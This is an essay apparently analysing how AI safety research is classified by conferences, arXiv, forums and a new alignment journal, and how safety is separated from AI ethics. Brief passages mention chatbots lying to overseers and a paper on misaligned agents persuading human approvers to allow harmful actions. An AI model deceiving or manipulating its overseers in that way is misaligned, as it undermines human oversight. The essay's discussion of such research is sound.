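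NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 topics and doesn't mention interpretability, safety, robustness or alignment. A year earlier, NeurIPS gave interpretability and safety as examples of "social and economic aspects of machine learning", alongside fairness and privacy. One of the ten topics in ICML's 2026 call is trustworthy machine learning, which covers reliability, causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy, robustness and safety. For its 2027 conference, ICLR groups safety with fairness and privacy under "societal considerations", but lists the interpretation of learned representations separately.

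In the table, "possibly" marks the closest fit where a call doesn't name the subject.

| Subject of the paper | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Possibly deep learning or language models | Trustworthy machine learning | Visualization or interpretation of learned representations |
| Robustness | Possibly generalization | Trustworthy machine learning | Possibly societal considerations |
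| Evaluation | Separate Evaluations & Datasets track | Evaluation | Datasets and benchmarks |
| Alignment | Possibly reinforcement learning or socio-technical aspects | Possibly trustworthy machine learning or reinforcement learning | Possibly societal considerations or reinforcement learning |

A team that uses a probe to test how often chatbots lie to the people overseeing them could reasonably submit the study to ICML under either evaluation or trustworthy machine learning. If it chose evaluation, anyone counting safety papers in the trustworthy area would miss the study. That count would also include many papers on fairness and privacy that have nothing to do with safety in the narrow sense. At ICLR, filing the study under interpretation would separate it from the papers on safety. ICLR's call for 2027 workshops differs from its main call by putting interpretability back under societal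 considerations.

Submission forms can offer more specific categories than the calls for papers. The Hugging Face dataset of ICML 2026 papers has 84 primary areas, and at ICLR 2026 authors could choose the area "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". One submission in that area described an attack on image-compression systems. It would be included in a count that treated the whole area as alignment research, but under Silva and Oduro's rules it would probably count as reliability research.

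Authors submitting to NeurIPS choose a track first and then a topic. They can't switch tracks later or submit the same paper to two. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track and widened it to treat evaluation as a scientific subject in its own right. The track accepts red-teaming, audits of existing tests and negative results. Its papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, and NeurIPS aims to review them just as strictly.

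Authors in the main track also choose a contribution type: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. NeurIPS gives reviewers separate guidance for each. A paper showing that a defence against jailbreaks fails could go to the main track as a negative result, or to the Evaluations & Datasets Track as a stress test. A count like Silva and Oduro's would include the paper only if it went to the main track.

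### Categories on arXiv

The preprint server arXiv has no category for AI safety either. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks advised safety researchers to post conceptual and philosophical work under computers and society, and technical work on deep learning under machine learning, computer vision or language. He warned against posting technical work only under artificial intelligence. More statistical papers could go under statistical machine learning.

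This is good advice for reaching the right readers, but it divides safety research by method. An essay on why AI systems might deceive their overseers would go under computers and society, while an experiment testing the idea would go under machine learning or language. A reader who followed only one category would miss part of the discussion.

Authors can list a paper in several categories, which reduces the problem. But a researcher with 28 papers on the server advised against adding many categories, because volunteer moderators for each one may check the paper. An author who expects trouble with moderation has a reason to choose only one, even if fewer people see the paper.

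### Specialised venues

Some venues have safety or alignment in their names. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a special track on AI alignment for its large general conference in Singapore in January 2026 (AAAI, 2025). The track's stated goal was to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". It covered interpretability, robustness, evaluation, value alignment, governance and the control of superintelligent systems.

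AAAI didn't transfer papers between this track and the main one, so authors had to commit to the alignment label. Reviewers also judged how well a paper engaged with earlier alignment research. This criterion should reduce the missing citations that caused friction in interpretability, but it could count against an outsider with a useful result who didn't know the alignment literature. If Silva and Oduro extended their count of main-track papers to 2026 using the same rule as for earlier years, they would exclude the papers that AAAI had explicitly labelled as alignment.

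Two other specialised meetings combine safety with a neighbouring field. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in February 2023, is a natural venue for research on attacks and defences. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, covers both safety and ethics, which the counts are meant to separate.

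Workshops use even more specific names. For its 2026 conference, ICML (2026) accepted workshops on technical AI governance, failures of AI agents, and the safety and security of agents "in the wild". In *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) invited work at any stage of completion on new methods, applications, evaluations and theory. The workshop is non-archival, meaning it doesn't publish a permanent version of papers, so authors can present early results there and submit the finished paper elsewhere.

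| Venue | Papers due | Decisions | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 20 weeks |
| AAAI-26, alignment track | 1 August 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 14 weeks |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Mechanistic interpretability workshop, ICML 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 5 weeks |

Authors who miss a conference's deadline have to wait for another conference. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, lists ICML's next deadline as 22 January 2027.

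### Forums and laboratory sites

Many safety researchers publish in places that are faster than conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers who expect very powerful AI within two years may not want to spend any of that time on formatting and peer review. ICLR's organisers, by contrast, tell experienced authors that they most want "slow science".

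LessWrong, a discussion forum, and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, let researchers publish as soon as a draft is ready. Readers can question an argument in public within hours, and later visitors can read the criticism and the reply. Conference reviewers may examine a paper more carefully, but often only its authors and the organisers see their comments. ICML now publishes reviews and discussions for its accepted papers, so this advantage of forums is shrinking.

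Comments on a forum post come from whoever happens to read it, and those readers may not include anyone with the right expertise. Authors can join the Alignment Forum only by gaining the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough by itself. Some academics also distrust LessWrong because of what else appears there. So people who share a post's assumptions can discuss it at length, while a specialist who would notice a mistake never reads it.

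Company websites are also fast, but the company decides what appears. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer a large internal review in which policy, communications and legal staff mostly commented on how a paper would look. He said this affected which projects people took on. A former researcher there also said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they point to a bias that would be hard to detect, because outsiders can't count the papers a company never released.

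### The appeal to use arXiv

In August 2022 a safety researcher urged forum authors to post their best work on arXiv as well. A preprint appears in Google Scholar and collects citations there, and other researchers can comfortably cite it. It also establishes priority more firmly than a forum post. The researcher thought the whole process would take less than an hour in the simplest cases.

Someone who had written evidence summaries for governments and companies replied that these summaries almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar or a publication database didn't index. A safety result could therefore be well known on LessWrong but missing from the advice a minister received.

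Other replies showed that converting a post was often much harder than an hour's work. Neel Nanda turned his forum post on "grokking", in which some networks suddenly improve long after they have memorised their training data, into a plain PDF, and arXiv rejected it. He then submitted a properly typeset version, which arXiv also rejected, without explanation. Hendrycks suggested that formatting had caused the first rejection and reported that a moderator had apparently liked the research. arXiv later rejected another researcher's long series on brain-like AI, which the researcher then put on a different server.

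Hendrycks suggested that authors should generally post only work that took more than 300 hours. He worried that a flood of weaker papers would turn the moderators against the whole field. Two researchers also reported how long it took to turn a forum post into a paper on the theory of rational agents. The first author spent perhaps 20 hours writing the post and 89 hours converting it, and the co-author spent another 20 to 60 hours. Much of that time went into new text, figures and references that improved the work, but some went into adjusting page margins.

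The results of such effort vary. One converted post, on the ways a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, was cited seven times in its first year and about 50 times after that. The same researcher had put two other papers on arXiv a year before the exchange, and Google hadn't yet recorded a citation for either. A preprint makes work easier to cite, but other researchers still have to find a use for it.

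### Why safety researchers skip conferences

Transformer reports that in 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described three reasons non-academic safety researchers had given him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They were already working with the people they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Krueger thought they were overlooking people they had never met who might have valuable expertise. He suggested that funders might have to make their support conditional on work that outsiders could follow.

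Krueger also gave an explanation he called cynical, that researchers protect themselves from competition by not publishing. He said newcomers then have to approach them to learn about the area, and more skilled outsiders are less likely to show that the work is wrong. Several people objected that forum posts are a poor barrier because they are free to read and often easier to follow than papers. They thought researchers really did avoid conferences because of the time they take. Krueger replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, and that incentives can affect people who aren't aware of them.

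The objectors seem right that the researchers aren't trying to keep others out, since they post their results on an open website. But Krueger's main complaint doesn't depend on motive, because outsiders can't build on a result they never hear of.

A safety researcher who also works on neuroscience gave the best defence of skipping conferences. He argued that, for some projects, getting a paper accepted could halve the time left for research or push people towards questions that suit reviewers. Academics already split results into too many papers and exaggerate how new they are, so rewarding publication could bring those habits into safety research. He contacted specialists directly, and believed that more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had published in journals.

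David Manheim, who has published both on forums and in journals, replied that few people are so active in contacting specialists. He also pointed out that most of the benefit of a publication goes to others, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Reviewers might also quickly show that some apparent progress duplicates earlier work. The history of steering vectors makes this plausible, and catching such duplication is probably the strongest reason to seek outside review, even for authors who don't need academic prestige.

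### A journal for alignment research

In 2026 a group of researchers announced a venue meant to be nearly as fast as a forum and as thorough as a good journal. In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) name the venue's three main innovations as paid and attributed review, published review summaries, and a workflow assisted by language models.

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel are the managing editors of the Alignment Journal. Eight senior editors have authority over what it publishes. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-chaired the AAAI alignment track; Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe agents; and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist. The journal also has seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson.

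The founders of the Alignment Journal argued that no existing venue suited alignment research well. In their view, traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the field, while machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding and rely on hurried reviewers. Workshops don't offer formal publications that help a researcher's career, and on forums a few popular posts get close attention while many others get none. The founders chose a journal over a new conference so that authors could submit at any time and editors could look for reviewers in other disciplines.

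Independent sources support the complaint about conference reviewing. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which had reviewed its papers in a single yearly batch, announced in October that it would take submissions all year round. It said that organisers who assign all reviewers at once tend to choose them for availability rather than expertise. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because authors who were also serving as reviewers had broken its rules on using language models. The Alignment Journal's founders planned to let reviewers use such models freely but hold them responsible for the result.

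### Paid reviewers and published summaries

The founders first proposed to pay between about $500 and $2,000 for a review. Their illustrative scheme amounts to

$\text{payment} = q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300s$

in dollars, where $p$ is the number of pages without appendices and $w$ is how many weeks before the four-week deadline the review arrives. The multiplier $q$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes the public summary and 0 if not. A standard review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $500 + 100 = 600$ dollars. An excellent review of the same paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1{,}000 + 200 + 300 = 1{,}500$.

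The journal's founders thought it reasonable to pay reviewers an average of about $3,000 per paper, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. The journal now pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, though the founders expected to adjust the amounts.

A smaller trial of paid reviewing came first, for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Reviewers could earn up to $500, and the cost was about $850 per paper. They submitted their first reports promptly but were slower to respond in the later discussion. This is weak evidence on whether paying reviewers works, because the conference also had deadlines, and the organisers described the results before they had paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought.

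Paying reviewers has some problems. Reviewers may resent an editor for rating their work as merely standard, and editors may favour their friends. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept the money, so the founders planned to let them direct it to a charity. Outsiders might also see the scheme as researchers handing philanthropic money to each other.

The published summary may matter more for credit. Most journals reduce several expert reports to a decision to accept or reject, and readers never learn what the experts thought. The Alignment Journal asks a reviewer to write a few paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses, relation to earlier work and likely audience. It first called this a "reviewer abstract" and now calls it a review summary. Under the founders' plan, authors don't have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewers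 can't settle on acceptable wording.

Reviewers are anonymous until the journal accepts a paper. It then publishes their names by default, and they can choose to sign the summary. A reviewer who points out that a method first appeared in a language-processing paper would get public credit, and readers would see the correction next to the authors' own abstract. Disputes like those over activation patching might then be settled when a paper is published instead of years later. But the journal publishes summaries only for accepted papers, so the plan does little about a reviewer who unfairly blocks a good one, as the founders acknowledged.

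### Claims that survive the removal of a model

The Alignment Journal's scope is much narrower than its name suggests. Each submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Suitable contributions include a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, a formal framework, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, and a conceptual argument precise enough that it could be shown to be wrong.

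To illustrate the rule, suppose the invented probe paper's main finding is that a probe on the fifteenth layer of one language model correctly classifies 85 per cent of a set of statements. The paper could not make any claim without that model and that set of statements.

Now suppose the researchers ask whether the probe detects falsehood or the model's disbelief. For each of $n$ training statements $x_i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the statement is false, let $b_i$ be 1 if the model disbelieves it, and let $f(x_i)$ be the probe's answer. If the model's beliefs are correct for every training statement, then $t_i = b_i$ throughout, and so

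$\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i) - t_i| = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i) - b_i|$

The probe has the same training error on both questions, so its training score doesn't show which one it has learned to answer. To find out, the researchers need statements the model is wrong about. This result is too simple for a journal article, but it holds for any model, any probe and any dataset of that kind.

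Some older work would also satisfy the rule. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a model's score, and their calculation doesn't depend on a particular set of pictures. The 2013 discovery of adversarial examples might even qualify if the rule is read literally, since Szegedy and colleagues found them in every network they tried, and the discovery would still hold without any one of those networks.

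The editors probably want more than a pattern that holds across several models, because their examples are all theoretical. They welcome experiments that support or challenge a general claim, but they also invite "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", which could easily be about a single model. Only the papers they accept will make clear how the two statements fit together.

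### What the journal leaves to conferences

The journal normally declines several common kinds of safety paper without review. Most have an obvious home elsewhere.

| Normally declined | Possible home |
|---|---|
| Interpretability findings without a formal claim about what they can establish | ICML (trustworthy machine learning), ICLR (interpretation), workshops |
| Evaluations without a theoretical or conceptual advance | NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets Track, ICML (evaluation) |
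| Benchmark and dataset papers | NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets Track, ICLR (datasets and benchmarks) |
| Attacks and defences that don't engage with theory | SaTML, ICML (trustworthy machine learning) |
| Training techniques without a principled basis, judged mainly by performance | Reinforcement learning or deep learning areas |
| Agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution | Position-paper tracks at NeurIPS and ICML |

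NeurIPS reserves its position-paper track for arguments about what should be done, so the track may be a good fit for an essay that the Alignment Journal considers not technical enough. The journal also declines surveys that don't offer a deep synthesis, and for now it is unlikely to review work on the ethics, governance or societal effects of AI.

These exclusions affect most safety research at the main conferences. Interpretability, alignment training, red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards make up 84 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Some of those papers contain enough theory to qualify, but many report the results of testing or training particular models. The theory of rational agents, which fits the journal very well, had shrunk to a tiny share of the safety papers by 2025.

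The editors have good reasons to start this way. They hold that a better benchmark score usually doesn't explain anything by itself, and conferences already publish thousands of papers that report one. Theoretical work on alignment has fewer venues and needs reviewers who can check proofs. MacKinlay and his colleagues also wanted a narrow scope at first so that researchers would know what the journal was for, and they left it to the editorial board to widen it later.

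The journal's policy on prior publication could split one project between two labels. It accepts expanded versions of conference papers if the authors add something substantial, such as new theory, but doesn't accept a paper that another journal or conference has published in the same form. A team might therefore publish an experiment at ICML under trustworthy machine learning and a theorem based on it in the Alignment Journal. The project would look like alignment research to someone who knew only the journal, but like part of a much broader category to someone who relied on ICML's areas.

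### Objections to the scope and the name

One early commenter asked why the founders called the journal "Alignment" when its scope was closer to theoretical AI safety. Some foundational work studies which systems would be safe even if they didn't share human values, so it isn't strictly about alignment. The objection is stronger because many machine learning researchers now use "alignment" to mean a stage of training, and the journal would reject a typical paper on that subject.

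The journal's name could affect how work published elsewhere is credited. Its founders want it to help outsiders, including funders, recognise the best alignment research. If it succeeds, a funder might conclude that work outside its scope is less important or isn't alignment research at all. A team that discovers a serious flaw in a widely used safeguard could then get less recognition than one that proves a modest theorem. The editors describe their scope as a starting point and don't claim to define the field, but readers may infer from the title that the journal covers all alignment research.

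Another objection is that important findings often come before the theory that explains them. Researchers found adversarial examples a year before Goodfellow and colleagues offered their explanation, and the reports of reward hacking that worried early safety researchers described particular systems. A rule that requires a general claim too early might encourage authors to attach weak mathematics to a good experiment. The rule does little harm for now, because conferences will still accept the experiment. It would do more if safety researchers came to see the journal as the only prestigious place to publish.

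Readers also asked about replications, which repeat earlier experiments to check them. The journal doesn't plan to publish ordinary replications at first, and one of its representatives thought they were less important in machine learning than in the physical sciences. It does want refutations of published results and failed attempts to formalise an idea, as long as the failure has a clear explanation. A failed replication that only shows a reported effect has disappeared might fit better in the NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets Track, which explicitly invites reproductions.

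Philosophers may also find the scope too narrow. One commenter who asked about highly speculative philosophy was told that scope remained a big question and that such work was hard to review, though the journal does accept moral philosophy and precise conceptual arguments. Another reader thought the announcement assumed the worldview of LessWrong and might put off other academics. The founders accepted the criticism and promised more conventional language. They will need to keep that promise to get neuroscientists and statisticians to review papers, which was one of their reasons for starting a journal.

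Forum authors face a further obstacle because submissions must already be on arXiv or one of four similar servers, with exceptions for kinds of paper that the suitable server doesn't allow. Someone in Nanda's position in 2022, with sound research that arXiv had rejected for unstated reasons, would have to find another server or ask the editors for an exception.

### Since submissions opened

The Alignment Journal's founders had hoped to take the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began by inviting selected authors, and on 22 October MacKinlay and colleagues announced that the journal was open to everyone. They eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission, though they expected to be slower at first.

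When the Alignment Journal opened, its home page showed a paper under review, which is how the journal invites researchers to volunteer as reviewers. The paper, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, is about AI agents that work for long periods and might not share their operators' goals. If people have to approve every important action, their attention becomes a bottleneck, and a capable agent may persuade them to approve something harmful. Other AI systems could do the approving instead, but they might be misaligned too.

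The paper belongs to control research, which is almost absent from the main conferences. It is the kind of work that the journal's founders said had no good venue, though one submission can't establish a pattern. If the journal accepts the paper, a count of conference papers still won't include it.

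## The line between AI safety and AI ethics

Most counts of safety papers separate AI ethics from safety, as does the Alignment Journal. AI ethics studies the harm that AI systems do to people and groups, for example through discrimination, loss of privacy or decisions that nobody is held responsible for. A biased hiring program and a model that helps someone build a weapon can both hurt people, so a broad definition of safety can cover both. Anyone who separates ethics from safety is also deciding who belongs to the safety field and whom governments should consult as safety experts.

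### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tested whether safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with people from their own side, as they should if the two are separate communities. They used a co-authorship network, which links any two authors who have written a paper together. They had already scored each paper by its share of safety keywords, and they pooled these scores for each author. Authors were "pure safety" if their papers matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Roytburg and Miller then dropped authors with only one paper in the collection, leaving 4,564 of 20,690.

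Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two authors of the same kind:

$\text{homophily} = \dfrac{L_{SS} + L_{EE}}{L}$

Roytburg and Miller measured the share of links that join two authors from the same field, $(L_{SS} + L_{EE})/L$, where $L_{SS}$ is the number of links between two safety authors, $L_{EE}$ the number between two ethics authors, and $L$ the total number of links. The share was 83.1 per cent. In a second network, where a link joins two papers that share an author, it was 71.2 per cent. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a few people who write in both fields and so create links between the two sets of papers.

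The paper describes the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors focused exclusively on one field, but that can't be quite right. It also reports homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. Together, the three figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. That leaves none for the mixed authors, who are 51 per cent of the people in the network. The 17 links also couldn't join a pure safety author to a pure ethics author, because the keywords in their joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The calculation must therefore have counted each mixed author as either a safety or an ethics author, presumably according to which field they leaned towards.

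With that split, links formed without regard to field would have a homophily of about 51 per cent. The observed figure is far higher, and Roytburg and Miller found it statistically significant against two kinds of random network. One keeps the links and shuffles the authors' labels. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes whom the author is linked to.

### How much of the divide the method creates

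Neither random network deals with a circularity in the labels. When two people write a paper together, its keywords go into both of their scores, so the paper that links them also pushes them towards the same label. Suppose that nobody has a field at all. Each author has two papers, a coin toss makes each paper safety or ethics, and a second toss picks a side for any author with one of each. Two authors who share one paper will each end up with that paper's label three times out of four, so the chance that their labels match is

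$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$

In a toy example where authors have no preference for their own field, homophily would be 62.5 per cent, and it would be higher if many pairs had written both of their papers together. One could make a fairer comparison by shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' labels, or by labelling each author using only the papers that the pair did not share. The separation between the fields is probably real, since 83.1 per cent is well above the toy figure, but it is likely smaller than the published comparison suggests.

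Dropping the single-paper authors probably lowered homophily, so it doesn't explain the result. Two people whose only paper is the same one always get the same label, so keeping them would have added many matching links. Of the authors who remained, 51 per cent were mixed, compared with only 9 per cent of those dropped. Just over half of the people with more than one paper had therefore used the vocabulary of both fields. Some of this is noise, because a single keyword is enough to count. The ethics list includes "transparency" and "hate speech", so a study of jailbreaks that produce hate speech could make all its authors mixed.

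Roytburg and Miller also calculated how many of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics authors run through the best-connected people. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, the shortest path from Ana to Chloe runs through Ben. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the underlying results are for authors.

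| Measure | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Bridging paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With the labels shuffled, the top 5 per cent still carry 86.4 per cent of the paths. The concentration therefore comes mostly from co-authorship itself, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, and is little evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller call the bridge fragile because the top 1 per cent carry no paths once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same happens in both random networks.

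The distance between authors in the co-authorship network is better evidence of a gap. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But the figure is even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0 per cent, while for pairs of safety authors it is 23.6 per cent. This looks more like one fairly dense community beside a scattered one than two closed camps. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that co-authorship can't show who reads whose work.

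### What the papers say about people

Silva and Oduro compared the content of AI safety and AI ethics. Their argument draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who held that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. They suspected AI safety researchers do something similar when they classify some harms as catastrophes and others as merely bias.

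In their data, 246 of 2,182 safety papers (11.3 per cent) mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics papers. Much of this gap follows from the definitions. They defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, which guaranteed a high figure for ethics papers. For safety papers, they did not count catastrophic risk or "harmful content" by itself as a mention of such harm. An abstract about stopping a model from helping to start a pandemic could therefore count as not mentioning harm to people. Interpretability papers also lower the safety figure. Only 2 per cent of them mention such harm, and without them the figure would be about 16 per cent.

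The two fields also use different kinds of evidence, which is harder to explain by definitions. About 1 per cent of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 9.8 per cent of ethics papers, and 0.8 per cent study deployed systems, compared with 4.8 per cent in ethics. Both fields mostly score models with automated metrics, but the share is higher in safety (94 per cent) than in ethics (69 per cent).

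Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of the safety papers mention race and that none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This finding partly depends on their class labels, although they treat it as independent of them. Under their scope rules, most work on social bias in language models counts as ethics, so most of the papers that would have mentioned race are left out of the safety group.

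The wording of the papers is a better test because it does not depend on how they were classified. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers with race as a central or substantial topic and recorded how each abstract describes the racial harm. Only 3 used safety terms, alone or alongside ethics terms. Where the papers appeared is also largely independent of the labels. Three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the race papers but only 2.5 per cent of the whole collection. The contrast is mainly with general machine learning conferences, since language conferences also published a larger share of the race papers (a third) than of the collection (a fifth).

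So the researchers who study racial harm rarely call it a safety problem, though we can't tell why from the count. They may think that safety researchers would ignore them, or they may prefer the vocabulary of a field that has studied discrimination for longer.

### When a safety measure causes the harm

The division is hardest to defend when a safety measure itself causes harm. Silva and Oduro point to studies of alignment training and of detoxification, which trains or steers a language model away from offensive text. Their detoxification example is evidently *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which applied four such methods to GPT-2.

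Xu and colleagues measured how well the model coped with different kinds of English by its perplexity:

$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each of the $N$ words, given those before it. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words. The test set paired inoffensive tweets in African American English with equivalents in what the researchers called White-Aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. Under one method at a strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

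The methods made the model less offensive, but people who judged its continuations of 100 prompts found them worse when the prompt was in African American English, and the model tended to change the subject. The cause was the data used to teach the methods what is offensive. Many of the people who labelled it didn't know the dialect and marked harmless sentences as toxic. Much real abuse also mentions minority groups, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" had become associated with toxicity. The methods learned to avoid the dialect and these words along with the abuse.

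Xu and colleagues begin their abstract by saying that language models must be both safe and equitable. They describe detoxification as work done "with safety in mind" and its damage as a loss of equity, which places the method in safety and its side effect in ethics. But they also describe the problem as brittleness under distribution shift, and the 2016 safety agenda included both distribution shift and negative side effects. "Published as ethics" refers to the paper's framing, since it appeared at a language conference.

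The example of alignment training probably comes from Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Aligned but Blind*, studied racial associations rather than dialect, comparing the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version. When asked directly whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to crime or weapons, the base model showed bias 49.6 per cent of the time and the aligned model 8.1 per cent. But when the models had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", biased pairings rose from 64.1 per cent in the base model to 91.4 per cent in the aligned model. An unbiased model would score about 50 per cent.

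Sun and colleagues used activation patching on a smaller version and found that the aligned model mostly represented "black" and "white" as colours. They think its safeguards were not triggered because it did not represent the question as one about race. Steering the model to represent the words as races cut the biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

Their data allow a milder reading. When the larger aligned model had to match first names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, biased pairings fell to 38.5 per cent, below the unbiased level. The high score may partly measure the model's associations with the colour black, and it is uncertain how often those would hurt anyone. Xu and colleagues give firmer evidence of harm, because people write to chatbots in African American English.

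Someone using the narrow definition could classify both studies as ethics and still accept their findings. But a team that tests a detoxification method only for offensive output would then report a safety gain and leave the method's harms for another field to discover. Drug trials are expected to report side effects along with benefits, and the same should apply to tests of safety methods.

### AI safety as a community

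This division has partly social causes. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, it grew out of overlapping circles interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

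They identify four activities that hold the community together and reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models, then reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. By then, the same community has influenced what the student worries about, which evidence seems convincing and where to look for work.

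This account helps explain how people can study neighbouring problems yet rarely meet. It also implies that newcomers join the field partly by learning its concerns and vocabulary, which researchers trained in law or sociology may not share. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and did not examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their study can't show that safety is unusually closed. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences and shared commitments.

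The community also only partly overlaps with the people who write safety papers. Of the 9,634 authors whom Roytburg and Miller classed as pure safety, 87 per cent had only one paper in the collection. Some of them surely post on the forums or publish elsewhere, but many others are probably students and engineers who worked on one jailbreak or training method and hold no particular view about the far future. Criticism of the community's philosophy may not apply to them, and the conference counts are a poor measure of the community's size.

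### Learning from systems that failed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) challenges the line between safety and ethics from an engineering perspective. It compares three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda with real failures, all from before the era of chatbots.

The example chosen for safe exploration was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software did not identify her, and the person meant to supervise it was looking at a phone. This resembles the known technical problem of making a system behave well while nobody is watching. But Uber's managers already had a way to check on its operators and rarely used it. Investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car at any time, but he had come to rely on it too much to react. Both companies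 had a safety mechanism that people did not use as its designers had assumed.

Their example of a side effect is a lawsuit over film-viewing records that Netflix released for a competition to improve its recommendations. The company stood to gain from the data while its customers bore the risk, so a better-specified objective would not have removed the conflict. Their example for scalable oversight is an IBM cancer adviser on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million. The system was trained on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented the use of patient records. It did not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on evidence from very few patients. The hospital ended the project before any doctor used the tool in a patient's care.

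Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should study how organisations build and run systems, start from real cases, and give the people affected a say in what counts as safe. Dobbe pursued the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*. Raji and Dobbe's cases are good evidence that technical problem lists are incomplete, but they don't show that every harm from a deployed system belongs under one label. Someone worried about loss of control could adopt the lesson about safety culture without changing the definition of safety.

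### The case for keeping the line

Defenders of a narrow definition of AI safety usually argue first that the risks it covers are more severe. Silva and Oduro quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called the possibility of machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued more bluntly that other issues stop mattering once everyone is dead.

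Some risks need different methods, which is a stronger argument for a separate field than severity alone, since hospitals treat both fractures and heart attacks. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to learn from failures, but nobody could study an accident that ended humanity after it happened. Researchers have to study such a risk beforehand through theory, forecasts and artificial tests, and reviewers who expect evidence from deployed systems might reject that work. A narrow label also makes it easier to see which topics are neglected. The 28 papers on control, scheming and similar dangers in Silva and Oduro's count would fall from 1.3 per cent of the safety class to 0.4 per cent of a class that combined safety with ethics, where they would be even easier to overlook.

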